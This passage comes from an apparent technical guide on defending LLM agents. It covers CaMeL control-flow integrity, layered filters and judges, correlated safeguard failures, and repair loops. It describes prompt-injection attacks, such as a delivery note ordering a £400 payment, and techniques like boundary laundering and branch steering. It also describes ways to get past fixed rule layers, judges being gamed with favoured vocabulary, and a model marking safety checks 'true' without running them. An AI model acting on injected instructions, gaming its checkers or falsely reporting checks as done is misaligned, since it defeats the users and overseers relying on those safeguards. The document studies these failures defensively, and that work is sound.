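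4. The interpreter attaches labels called *capabilities* to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as code examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Suppose the delivery note contains an instruction to send £400 to another account. The program has no such step, and the model that wrote the program never reads the note. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this *control-flow integrity*, meaning that untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one. The guarantee holds however the attacker words the note, because it does not depend on detecting the injection.

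CaMeL does not verify that the note is true, so a forged one can still produce "damaged: yes" and a £40 refund, although a policy could require the amount to come from the shop's own order record. It also treats the user's request as trusted. That is reasonable when the user is a member of staff, but the shop would have to treat an anonymous customer's message as data too.

### What CaMeL costs, and its successors

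*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in performance in systems where several agents work together. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if an order turns out to have shipped in two parcels, an ordinary agent can look up the second one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for that.

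They measured security on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%, accounted for nearly all of the successful attacks without CaMeL. Fable 5's rate without it was only 1.5% and GPT-5.5's was zero, so for the strongest models these tests show a clear drawback and hardly any benefit. The case for using CaMeL with those models depends on attacks that the benchmark lacks, and it is fairly good, since Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers broke every frontier model tested.

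The attacks behind the remaining 0.2% exploited the handover between agents. A coordinating agent copied text from an untrusted source into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. Task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for the two strongest models. The current software can miss some indirect dependencies, so its guarantee is weaker than the design's.

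CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before it hits a forbidden step. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible states and tests every path against rules such as:

*AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))*

This means that at every point on every path, if the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the privileged model uses it to rewrite the program, up to a fixed number of times. This repair loop runs before the agent has done anything it might have to undo. The map simplifies how program loops behave, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

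Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect in this way, because the planner has to anticipate pages it will never see. Foerster and colleagues had their planner write programs with about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. It was still vulnerable to what they call *branch steering*, in which an attacker uses something like a fake cookie notice to make the program take a branch that the planner wrote for a harmless purpose but that causes harm in that situation. They tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, and devised attacks to defeat each check.

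A successor called COBRA, from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), completed 36 of 86 matched tasks, while the design by Foerster and colleagues completed 22. The two systems ran on different versions of the benchmark, which may explain part of the gain. COBRA can also restrict which parts of a website the agent uses. In a small set of browser tasks, the agent still completed 10 of the 11 tasks it had completed earlier when these checks were tightened from whole sites to particular endpoints and form fields.

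### Layered filters against prompt injection

Anthropic's agents use filters at two points. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and a classifier can block a dangerous tool call on its way out. A setting called *auto mode* combines the two. The company's September 2026 system card gives these results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Safeguards added | Attempts per scenario | Attack success rate, before and after | Scenarios with at least one success |
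|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probes | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Probes | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 36 of 40 after, 38 before |
| Computer use | Probes | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Auto mode | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

In both coding tests, the probes cut the attacker's success rate by about 78%. But an attacker with 200 tries needs only one success, and the stronger attacker still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test unusually favorable to the attacker, an automated tool that had trained on the same scenarios. The browser test gave the attacker less of this advantage because it reused attacks developed against an older model.

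The same layer can reduce attacks much more on one model than on another. With extended thinking, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% against Claude Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% against Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a filter also doesn't guarantee a large improvement. In earlier browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic called even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk.

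The fallback to Opus 4.8 worked against these safeguards. In the stronger coding test, it handled about 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser tests, however, 8 of the 29 successful attacks did not involve a fallback, so Paddo overstates the result in claiming that the fallback accounted for every successful attack in all the tests.

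Anthropic says an attack must defeat the probes and the tool-call classifier "independently" to succeed, but separate checks can still miss the same attacks. Anthropic also published these attack rates without saying how much legitimate work the probes and classifier interrupted, so readers can't compare that disruption with CaMeL's.

### Usefulness and attention

Strict limits make an agent less useful, as CaMeL's lost tasks show. Constant requests for approval are also a problem, because a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. If the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day and a person spends a minute checking each one, the checks take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. If two are fraudulent, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time.

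Automatic limits can reduce the reviewer's workload. Suppose only 30 of those refunds exceed £100. The shop can let the assistant pay the smaller ones within the daily limit and send the 30 to a person. The reviewer then has half an hour's work and a better reason to look closely. The shop will lose some small sums to fraud that a careful reviewer might have caught. It also has to add up the refunds on each order, or a thief will split a £400 claim into four.

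GAAP reduces the number of questions by having the user decide only once whether a particular recipient may have a particular piece of data, then applying that decision to later tasks. But a careless approval also applies to later tasks until the user changes it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, instead now defaults to auto mode, which uses a classifier to select which tool calls to block. This takes less of the user's attention, but the classifier can miss an attack, so an agent that can delete a company's records still needs a limit on deletions that doesn't depend on the classifier.

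## Calculating what an added layer is worth

A second filter helps only against attacks that get past the first, so its overall miss rate does not show how much it would add. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the pair might miss anywhere from none to 10%, depending on *correlated failure*, the tendency of two checks to miss the same cases more often than independence predicts.

### The joint miss rate

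Suppose the shop runs two layers on the same harmful requests. For each request, let *A* be 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 otherwise, and define *B* the same way for the second layer. The averages of *A* and *B* are the two miss rates, *p₁* and *p₂*. The product *AB* is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation *ρ* multiplied by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is always 0 or 1, with average *p*, has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Therefore:

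*joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to defences for language models. The identity is exact, provided both layers check the same input. If one layer rewrites the prompt before the other reads it, their separately measured miss rates no longer describe how the two perform together.

For two layers that each miss 10%, the formula gives:

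| Correlation | Joint miss rate | Reduction from adding the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 1% | 9 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 3.6 points |
| 1 (full overlap) | 10% | None |

When both layers have the same miss rate *p*, adding the second reduces the overall miss rate by (1 − *ρ*) × *p*(1 − *p*), so a correlation of 0.3 removes 30% of the second layer's benefit. The layer may still be well worth adding. But if each layer misses 10% of attacks, the pair misses 3.7% instead of the 1% that independence predicts, which is serious for a developer who has promised a miss rate of 1%.

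When two layers have different miss rates, their misses can overlap completely even if their correlation is well below 1. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and another misses 20%, the worst case is that the weaker layer also misses everything the stronger one misses. The pair then misses 5%, so the weaker layer adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.46. Comparing raw correlations across pairs with different miss rates is therefore misleading. Correlation can also be negative, in which case the pair does better than independence predicts. Anthropic's probe and its external classifiers were worth combining because their correlation was low.

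In a veto stack, the combined false-alarm rate is the sum of the two layers' own rates, *f₁ + f₂*, minus the share of legitimate requests that both block. For given values of *f₁* and *f₂*, the stack blocks fewer legitimate requests when the layers' false alarms overlap more.

When layers are independent, their miss rates multiply and their false-alarm rates roughly add, so each extra layer is worth less than the last. If each of the shop's layers independently misses 10% of attacks and blocks 2% of legitimate requests, and 100 of its 100,000 requests are attacks, a second layer stops 9 more attacks and blocks nearly 2,000 more legitimate requests. A third stops about one more attack and blocks another 1,900 legitimate requests.

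### Rules and judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real layers miss the same cases. The test used 1,119 actions an agent might propose, such as shell commands and changes to cloud accounts. A layer missed a case if it let through one of the 560 actions labelled "block". Yang used the 379 safe actions to count false alarms. The remaining 180 actions deserved only a warning and counted as neither misses nor false alarms.

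One layer was a set of 174 pattern-matching rules from AgentTrust, Yang's own software for intercepting agents' actions. The other four were LLM judges: GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Each layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person. A referral counts as a catch in the figures below.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
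|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rule layer and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |

The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges, Opus and Haiku, and slightly below zero between the rule layer and Opus. Opus alone missed 59 actions. Adding Haiku reduced the misses to 29, and adding the rule layer instead reduced them to 7, even though the rule layer is less accurate than Haiku on its own.

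Yang converts joint miss rates into a number of equivalent independent layers. If *k* independent layers each miss a share *g* of attacks, together they miss *gᵏ*. Setting this equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for *k* gives:

*equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)*

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p₁p₂*). The calculations for the two pairs are:

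- **Haiku and Opus:** ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054) = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 ≈ 1.3.
- **Rules and Opus:** ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.1188) = −4.38 ÷ −2.13 ≈ 2.1.

Two judges therefore give as much protection as about one and a third independent layers, and the rule layer with one judge gives as much as two. Across all the pairs, the value ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 layers for two judges and from 1.80 to 2.13 for the rule layer with one judge.

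Full overlap gives a score of exactly 1 only when the two layers have equal miss rates. If one layer misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 50% of the same attacks, they score 1.62 even when the weaker layer catches nothing that the other misses. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score alongside each result. For the two pairs above it is 1.00 and 1.06, so unequal miss rates do not explain the difference between their scores.

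Using judges from different companies did not help much. Yang added a judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its pairs with the other four scored 1.31 to 1.43. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem in panels that decide by majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics is *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. By this formula, the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0% and its best single member 71.8%.

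Yang's pattern also held despite large changes in the judges' individual accuracy. The main test used Sonnet 5, which missed 95 actions. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, but the judge pairs still scored 1.24 to 1.69 and the rule pairs 1.80 to 2.39. Fixing the versions was sensible because in the main test Anthropic's service had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with Opus 4.8.

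The result for rules and judges is less certain than the one for pairs of judges. The score of 2.1 is based on seven shared misses, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 2.5. Yang detected no correlation between the rule layer and the judges, but a further test could not establish that any pair was close enough to independent to be called independent.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before LLM judges existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the majority answer. Advocates assumed that independently written versions would have independent failures.

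Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding when to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

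Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, only about 126 tests would have had shared failures, based on the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, a program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student tested for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

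Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that calculations based on independence could overstate the value of diversity, not that diversity was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average ten times more reliable than single programs, but some trios were considerably worse than some single programs. The average benefit therefore does not show how much a particular stack will gain.

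Independent authors can make the same mistakes because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, turned this idea into a model. For each input *x*, let *θ(x)* be the chance that a newly written program fails on it. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability *θ(x)²*. Averaging over all inputs gives:

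*joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ*

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the rate at which the programs fail together is higher than the product of their individual failure rates, even though neither team influenced the other.

The same thing can happen with filters. Suppose a tenth of the attacks on the shop read like ordinary complaints. Two judges each miss 55% of these and 5% of all other attacks, which gives each an overall miss rate of 10%. Suppose also that the judges' mistakes are independent within each group. Both judges still miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25% of attacks, more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

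*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs built by different methods, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for the other. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance, and a covariance can be negative. Suppose the shop replaces one of its judges with a layer that handles ordinary-looking complaints well but misses 55% of attacks in encoded text, which make up another tenth of all attacks. The new layer's overall miss rate is also 10%, but the new pair misses only 0.75% of attacks, compared with the 1% expected if the layers failed independently.

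Yang's results contain a real example of this. The 560 actions came from three collections. Yang had tuned the rules on one and patched gaps that a second exposed, and the rule layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each. The third collection covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, and there the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%). Yang's figures imply that the Opus judge missed only one of those 87.

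The rules were therefore weakest where Opus was strongest. Without those 87 actions, 473 remain, of which the rule layer missed 29 and Opus missed 58. If the two missed actions independently, they would share between 3 and 4 misses, but they shared 6. When Yang compared actions only with others in the same collection, the rule layer's misses were positively associated with those of all four judges, although none of the associations was statistically significant. The apparent independence thus comes partly from the mixture of cases, so a company whose agent never touches cloud accounts should not expect the same result.

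Even if a rule layer is perfectly independent of its partner, it still lets through about half of what the partner misses if it misses 53% of attacks itself. In the first collection that Yang's rules had not been written for, pairing a judge with the rules was no longer clearly better than pairing it with another judge. The pattern also weakened on another team's set of risky shell scripts, where every layer missed most cases, and the rule layer and the judges were only about midway between full overlap and independence.

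### Shared difficulty or shared mechanism

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard to assess, or because they have the same blind spot, perhaps from similar training data. The reason matters for choosing a remedy, though not for measuring the current joint miss rate. If a message gives no sign of whether a refund claim is honest, another judge reading the same message is unlikely to help, but a check of the order record might. If the judges share a blind spot, the shop could instead look for a model trained differently.

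To separate the two causes, a researcher needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the pair of layers being compared. Yang scored each action by how many layers outside that pair missed it. When the score used only the two remaining judges, difficulty accounted for 54% of the pair's excess joint misses. Adding the rule layer reduced that to 32%, because its misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for judges. Counting referrals to a person as misses raised the figures to 62% and 48%.

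Kohli measured difficulty by disagreement among 100 human annotators and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from the accuracy that independent votes would have reached. Dividing the examples more finely by difficulty raised the share to 13.5%. Kohli's task and outcome were different from Yang's, so these percentages are not directly comparable, but the choice of difficulty measure probably explains part of the gap. A blind spot common to all language models counts as difficulty when other language models set the score, and as a weakness the models share when people set it. Neither measure can completely separate difficulty from shared weaknesses.

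One can also test for a particular shared weakness. Yang marked the actions that concealed a command, for example by encoding it, and found that they defeated two judges at once less often than other actions of similar difficulty. This is only weak evidence against concealment as the cause, because there were at most three joint misses among the concealed actions, and it does not rule out other shared weaknesses.

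Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may also change the mix of faults. Compilers and tests may remove mistakes peculiar to one program more easily than shared ones, which may come from hard parts of the problem or typical human misconceptions. If so, debugging makes each program more reliable, but a higher proportion of the remaining faults are shared.

### Choosing the next layer

Developers usually improve a stack by strengthening one of its layers or adding another. Yang's results show that a layer's performance alone can be a poor guide to either choice.

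An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. It caught 19 harmful actions that the original rules had missed, 17 of them in the troublesome collection. But all four judges already caught those 17, and adding the pack to the original rules and any three judges stopped no additional harmful actions. The pack could still help someone who runs the rules without judges, and this one result does not show that better rules are always redundant.

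The pack also lowered the equivalent-layer score for the rules with Opus on those 87 actions, from 1.75 to 1.61, although the pair still missed the same single action. The score fell because the rule layer had become more accurate, which lowered the number of shared misses the formula predicts. A developer who chose layers by this score alone would have had a reason to leave out the pack, even though it improved the rules and did no harm.

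It is more informative to count the actions that an existing stack misses and the new layer catches. Yang did this for every trio of the four judges and added up the results, so the same action can count more than once.

| Layer added to three judges | Extra catches, if a referral counts as a catch | Extra catches, if a referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 31 | 86 |
| Rule layer with cloud pack | 31 | 86 |
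| Fourth judge | 21 | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 2 | 9 |

The blocklist missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own. It still added a few catches, while the cloud pack added none to the rule layer's total. The full set of rules added far more than the blocklist did, so those few catches don't make the blocklist a good layer.

The difference between the columns comes mostly from GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. When referrals count, it seems to be by far the most accurate judge, and stacks that contain it have few misses left for the rule layer to catch. As the fourth judge, GPT-5.5 received credit for all 21 extra catches, but it blocked only 13 of those actions and referred the other 8.

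Yang found five conclusions that changed with the method of counting. In an earlier set of verdicts, whether rules or another judge was the better addition depended on how referrals were counted. The rule layer added 68 catches and a fourth judge added 21 when referrals counted as misses, but the rule layer added 20 and the judge 22 when referrals counted as catches.

The right method depends on what happens after the referral, which Yang had no data on. If the shop holds a refund until staff have examined it, and they usually recognise fraud, most referrals are catches. If the software pays the refund when nobody responds within a day, many of them are misses. A developer can measure this instead of assuming it by sending known frauds through the referral queue and recording how many the staff stop.

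### When attackers know the rules

Nobody in Yang's tests adapted their actions to get past the layers, so the joint miss rates describe only these collections of cases. An attacker who has studied the defences can change both the miss rates and the correlation.

The rule layer is particularly exposed to this because its patterns are fixed. An attacker who knows all 174 can look for a harmful action that matches none of them. If the attacker succeeded every time and the Opus judge still missed 10.5% of the reworded actions, the pair would miss 10.5%, about eight times the measured 1.3%. The judge's miss rate may rise too, since the attacker also controls the text the judge reads. Alotaibi and Ahmed did test layers against attackers who adapted to them, in a seven-defence experiment described in "Testing the assembled pipeline and correcting its failures".

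## Building a loop that repairs and rechecks an output

The calculations so far treat a block as the end of a request. In a repair loop, the failed draft goes back to the model instead. In outline:

```
draft = model(task)
repairs = 0
repeat:
    faults = run every check on draft
    if there are no faults:
        release draft and stop
    if a fault is unsuitable for repair, or repairs = limit:
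        refuse or escalate, and stop
    draft = model(task, draft, faults)
    repairs = repairs + 1
```

With a limit of three repairs, the model writes at most four drafts, and the pipeline checks all four. Some faults should never enter the loop. For example, if text in a delivery note has hijacked the model into proposing a £400 payment for a £40 kettle, detailed feedback could help it get the payment through. "Choosing between refusing, repairing and regenerating" covers which faults to repair.

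Ordinary software should run the loop. If the model counts the repair attempts or checks whether its own draft is good enough, an error in either can release a bad draft.

*LLM with Guardrails*, an example in the documentation for the workflow tool Conductor, allows one repair. A pattern match and a small model screen the request, and a larger model answers it. The small model then checks the answer against a written policy. If the answer fails, the small model writes a specific instruction for fixing it, the larger model applies the instruction, and the small model checks the result. A second failure ends the workflow with an error code.

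An application built on the example could also show the customer the draft that failed, because the final output keeps the original answer in the field called "answer" and puts the repaired one in a separate field.

### What a pass means

| Validator | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The required fields are present, with permitted types, formats and values | A false value in the correct format |
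| Test | The output behaved as expected in the cases tested | Its behaviour in every other case |
| Static analyser, which examines code without running it | The code matches none of the fault patterns the analyser looks for | Faults that have no pattern, or that appear only when the code runs |
| LLM judge | A model considered the output acceptable | Anything the model overlooks or misjudges |

A loop can repair only what its validator detects. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) gave a model 15 programming tasks and let the loop use one test for each. All 15 first answers passed, so the loop stopped without repairing anything. One of the 15 failed the full set of hidden tests.

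An LLM judge can assess things no schema covers, such as whether a reply is rude, but its assessment can be badly wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that never released the memory it claimed and would eventually crash. The judge scored the program's robustness at 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 1. Four rounds of rewriting the judge's scoring guide brought no improvement. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 42.6% to 51.9%.

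Repeated attempts against the same judge make its errors more dangerous. Wahi ran loops that rewrote an agent's instructions until its work scored better. One loop filled the agent's explanations with vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no better at finding defects. Wahi's loops changed instructions instead of single outputs, but a model that revises one answer against a judge's objections could also raise its score without improving the answer. Wahi therefore rejects any change that fails a deterministic check, even if the judge approves it.

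### One clinical record

In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, Shen (2026) tested a repair loop that checked each output against a schema. Three small open models, from Alibaba, Meta and Google, each read 320 invented clinical scenarios and produced a structured record for each one, with fields such as diagnosis code, procedure code and dose. The prompt already listed the rules and gave two examples of correct records. When a record failed, the software returned it to the same model with the scenario, the schema and a list of the faulty fields.

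The record below is made up, but Shen found errors of each kind it contains. The schema requires a procedure code that is either five digits or one of a few standard letter codes, and a dosing frequency from a list of seven US abbreviations.

| Field | First draft | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure code | CPT_74140 | 74140 | 74140 |
| Frequency | BD | bid | BID |
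| Dose unit | mg | mg | mg |
| Verdict | Two faults | One fault | Pass |

"BD" and "BID" both mean twice a day, but US record systems expect "BID". The first repair removes the prefix from the procedure code and uses the right abbreviation but in the wrong case, so the validator rejects the record again. The second repair corrects the case.

Across the three models, 854 of 960 records (89.0%) passed before any repair and 950 (99.0%) afterwards. Of the 106 that failed at first, 77 passed after one repair and another 19 after a second. A third repair fixed none of the remaining ten. The loop needed only 1.11 to 1.20 model calls per record on average, because most records needed no repair. Shen also reports that no record went from passing to failing, but this is weak evidence that repairs are safe, since the loop releases a passing record without revising it.

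These figures measure only whether the records were correctly formatted. Shen did not assess whether any diagnosis or treatment was correct, and the validator would accept a well-formed code that does not exist. It would also accept a record that prescribes the wrong drug twice a day, provided the frequency is written as "BID". A hospital may not need a model to fix faults this regular. A few lines of code could change "BD" to "BID" and strip the prefix, with less risk of changing something else.

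A repair can make a record valid but less accurate. One record that never passed validation gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, which was not among the five units the schema allowed. The model could have made the record pass by writing "mg", but that would have changed the dose. The schema needs correcting in this case, so a person should review it.

The schema also requires two safety flags, for allergy checking and drug-interaction screening, to be set to "true". If the model writes "false" because it did not run a check, the loop returns the record as faulty, and the easiest repair is to write "true" without checking anything. The software that performs the allergy check should set that flag.

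### When a model checks its own work

Early repair loops often used the same model to write, criticise and revise an answer. Self-Refine (2023) did this without further training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had the model criticise and revise its answers according to written principles, then used the revisions as training data.

In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Some successes reported elsewhere had relied on information about the correct answer, which a deployed system would not have.

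Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a narrower version of that finding. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction improved results with or without outside sources, but more consistently with them. Stav and colleagues tested five models with no outside feedback and found the largest gains on logic problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On those problems, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on harder questions of reasoning and knowledge.

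A model that is usually right has more to lose from reconsidering. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects. If *a* is the accuracy before revision, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

*change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah*

Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions correctly. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right answers wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points because the model had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. At the same two rates, accuracy would have risen by 14.8 points from a starting level of 50%. Across 29 open models and three tasks, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations.

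A reliable outside validator removes most of this danger because it sends back only drafts that fail. A model that validates its own work does not give the same protection. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models got worse at recognising correct answers as the loop continued, although their corrections still did more good than harm overall.

### Choosing an independent checker

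Models are also worse at catching their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured an average "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that models could correct in outside text but missed in their own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models accepted their own wrong answers to questions about medical images more readily than other models' wrong answers, even in a fresh session that hid which model had written each answer.

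*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers across 37 models and nine sets of problems. It measured a checker's gain as the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that are correct. If 60% of a model's answers are correct and 80% of those the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the model that wrote the answers, and smallest when a model checked its own answers.

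A different model is not always a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A small outside model did no better than Opus.

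If software can recompute an answer, a team should run that check before asking any model to judge the output. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a business agent whose loop used the office program LibreOffice to recalculate its results. It also found that the model that generated the work assessed it less well than a separate observer did, even with outside signals like these.

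The developer must also decide which inputs the checker receives. Conductor's judge reads the draft and the policy but never the customer's request, because an attacker could use the request to address the judge directly. Leaving out the request reduces accuracy somewhat, as it does for a filter that reads only the answer. Without the order, for example, the judge cannot check whether £40 is the right refund. The shop can partly solve this by giving its rule layer the price from the order record and its judge only the text of the reply. The judge is still exposed to an attack in the delivery note if the reply quotes it.

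### Feedback that a model can use

Ray and Goyal tested what a validator should tell the model after a failure. They used 50 small text adventures from TextWorld, which generates games played by typing commands. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. A model submitted a plan of up to four commands, and the game ran it. The model had four attempts in all.

In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. The original error message was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state", which referred to the second command because numbering started at zero. A more detailed version gave the location of the fault and the observed value, "open chest". The most detailed version also listed up to 12 commands the game would accept at that point, including one to take the spork from the chest.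 When the model was given that list, its next plan won the game.

| Feedback after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and observed value | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same three, in named fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

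Most of the gain came from the alternatives. Telling the model where it had gone wrong added only four wins for one model and one win for the other, and the format hardly mattered. More attempts did not make up for a lack of better information. Raising the limit from four attempts to eight in 15 of the games produced no extra wins with the original message.

These were two small models in very small games, where a list of 12 valid commands may well include the winning one. Few real tasks have such a short list. When a validator cannot list the alternatives, Ray and Goyal advise having it report only the information it has. For a refund, it could return "amount: £400; price paid: £40; permitted: up to £40". For the tone of an apology, it can at most quote the offending sentence and the rule it breaks.

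A model repairing an output also needs the original task, or its fix may pass the validator without doing what the customer asked. *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning* (Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop to write control software for a gas heater. The repair prompt contains the original instructions, the error message and the whole failed file.

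Even perfect feedback does not guarantee a repair. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with rules that software could check exactly, such as a precise word count. After each draft, the software listed every remaining fault, and the models had eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The models differed in how well they revised, not only in their first drafts. When four local models revised identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded far more often than the other three. A developer who replaces the model inside a loop therefore has to test the loop again.

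### Why every check runs again

A repair can break something that worked. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied loops in which Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both now old models, wrote configuration files for cloud servers and storage. A static analyser checked the files' security settings and returned any failures to the model, for up to five repairs.

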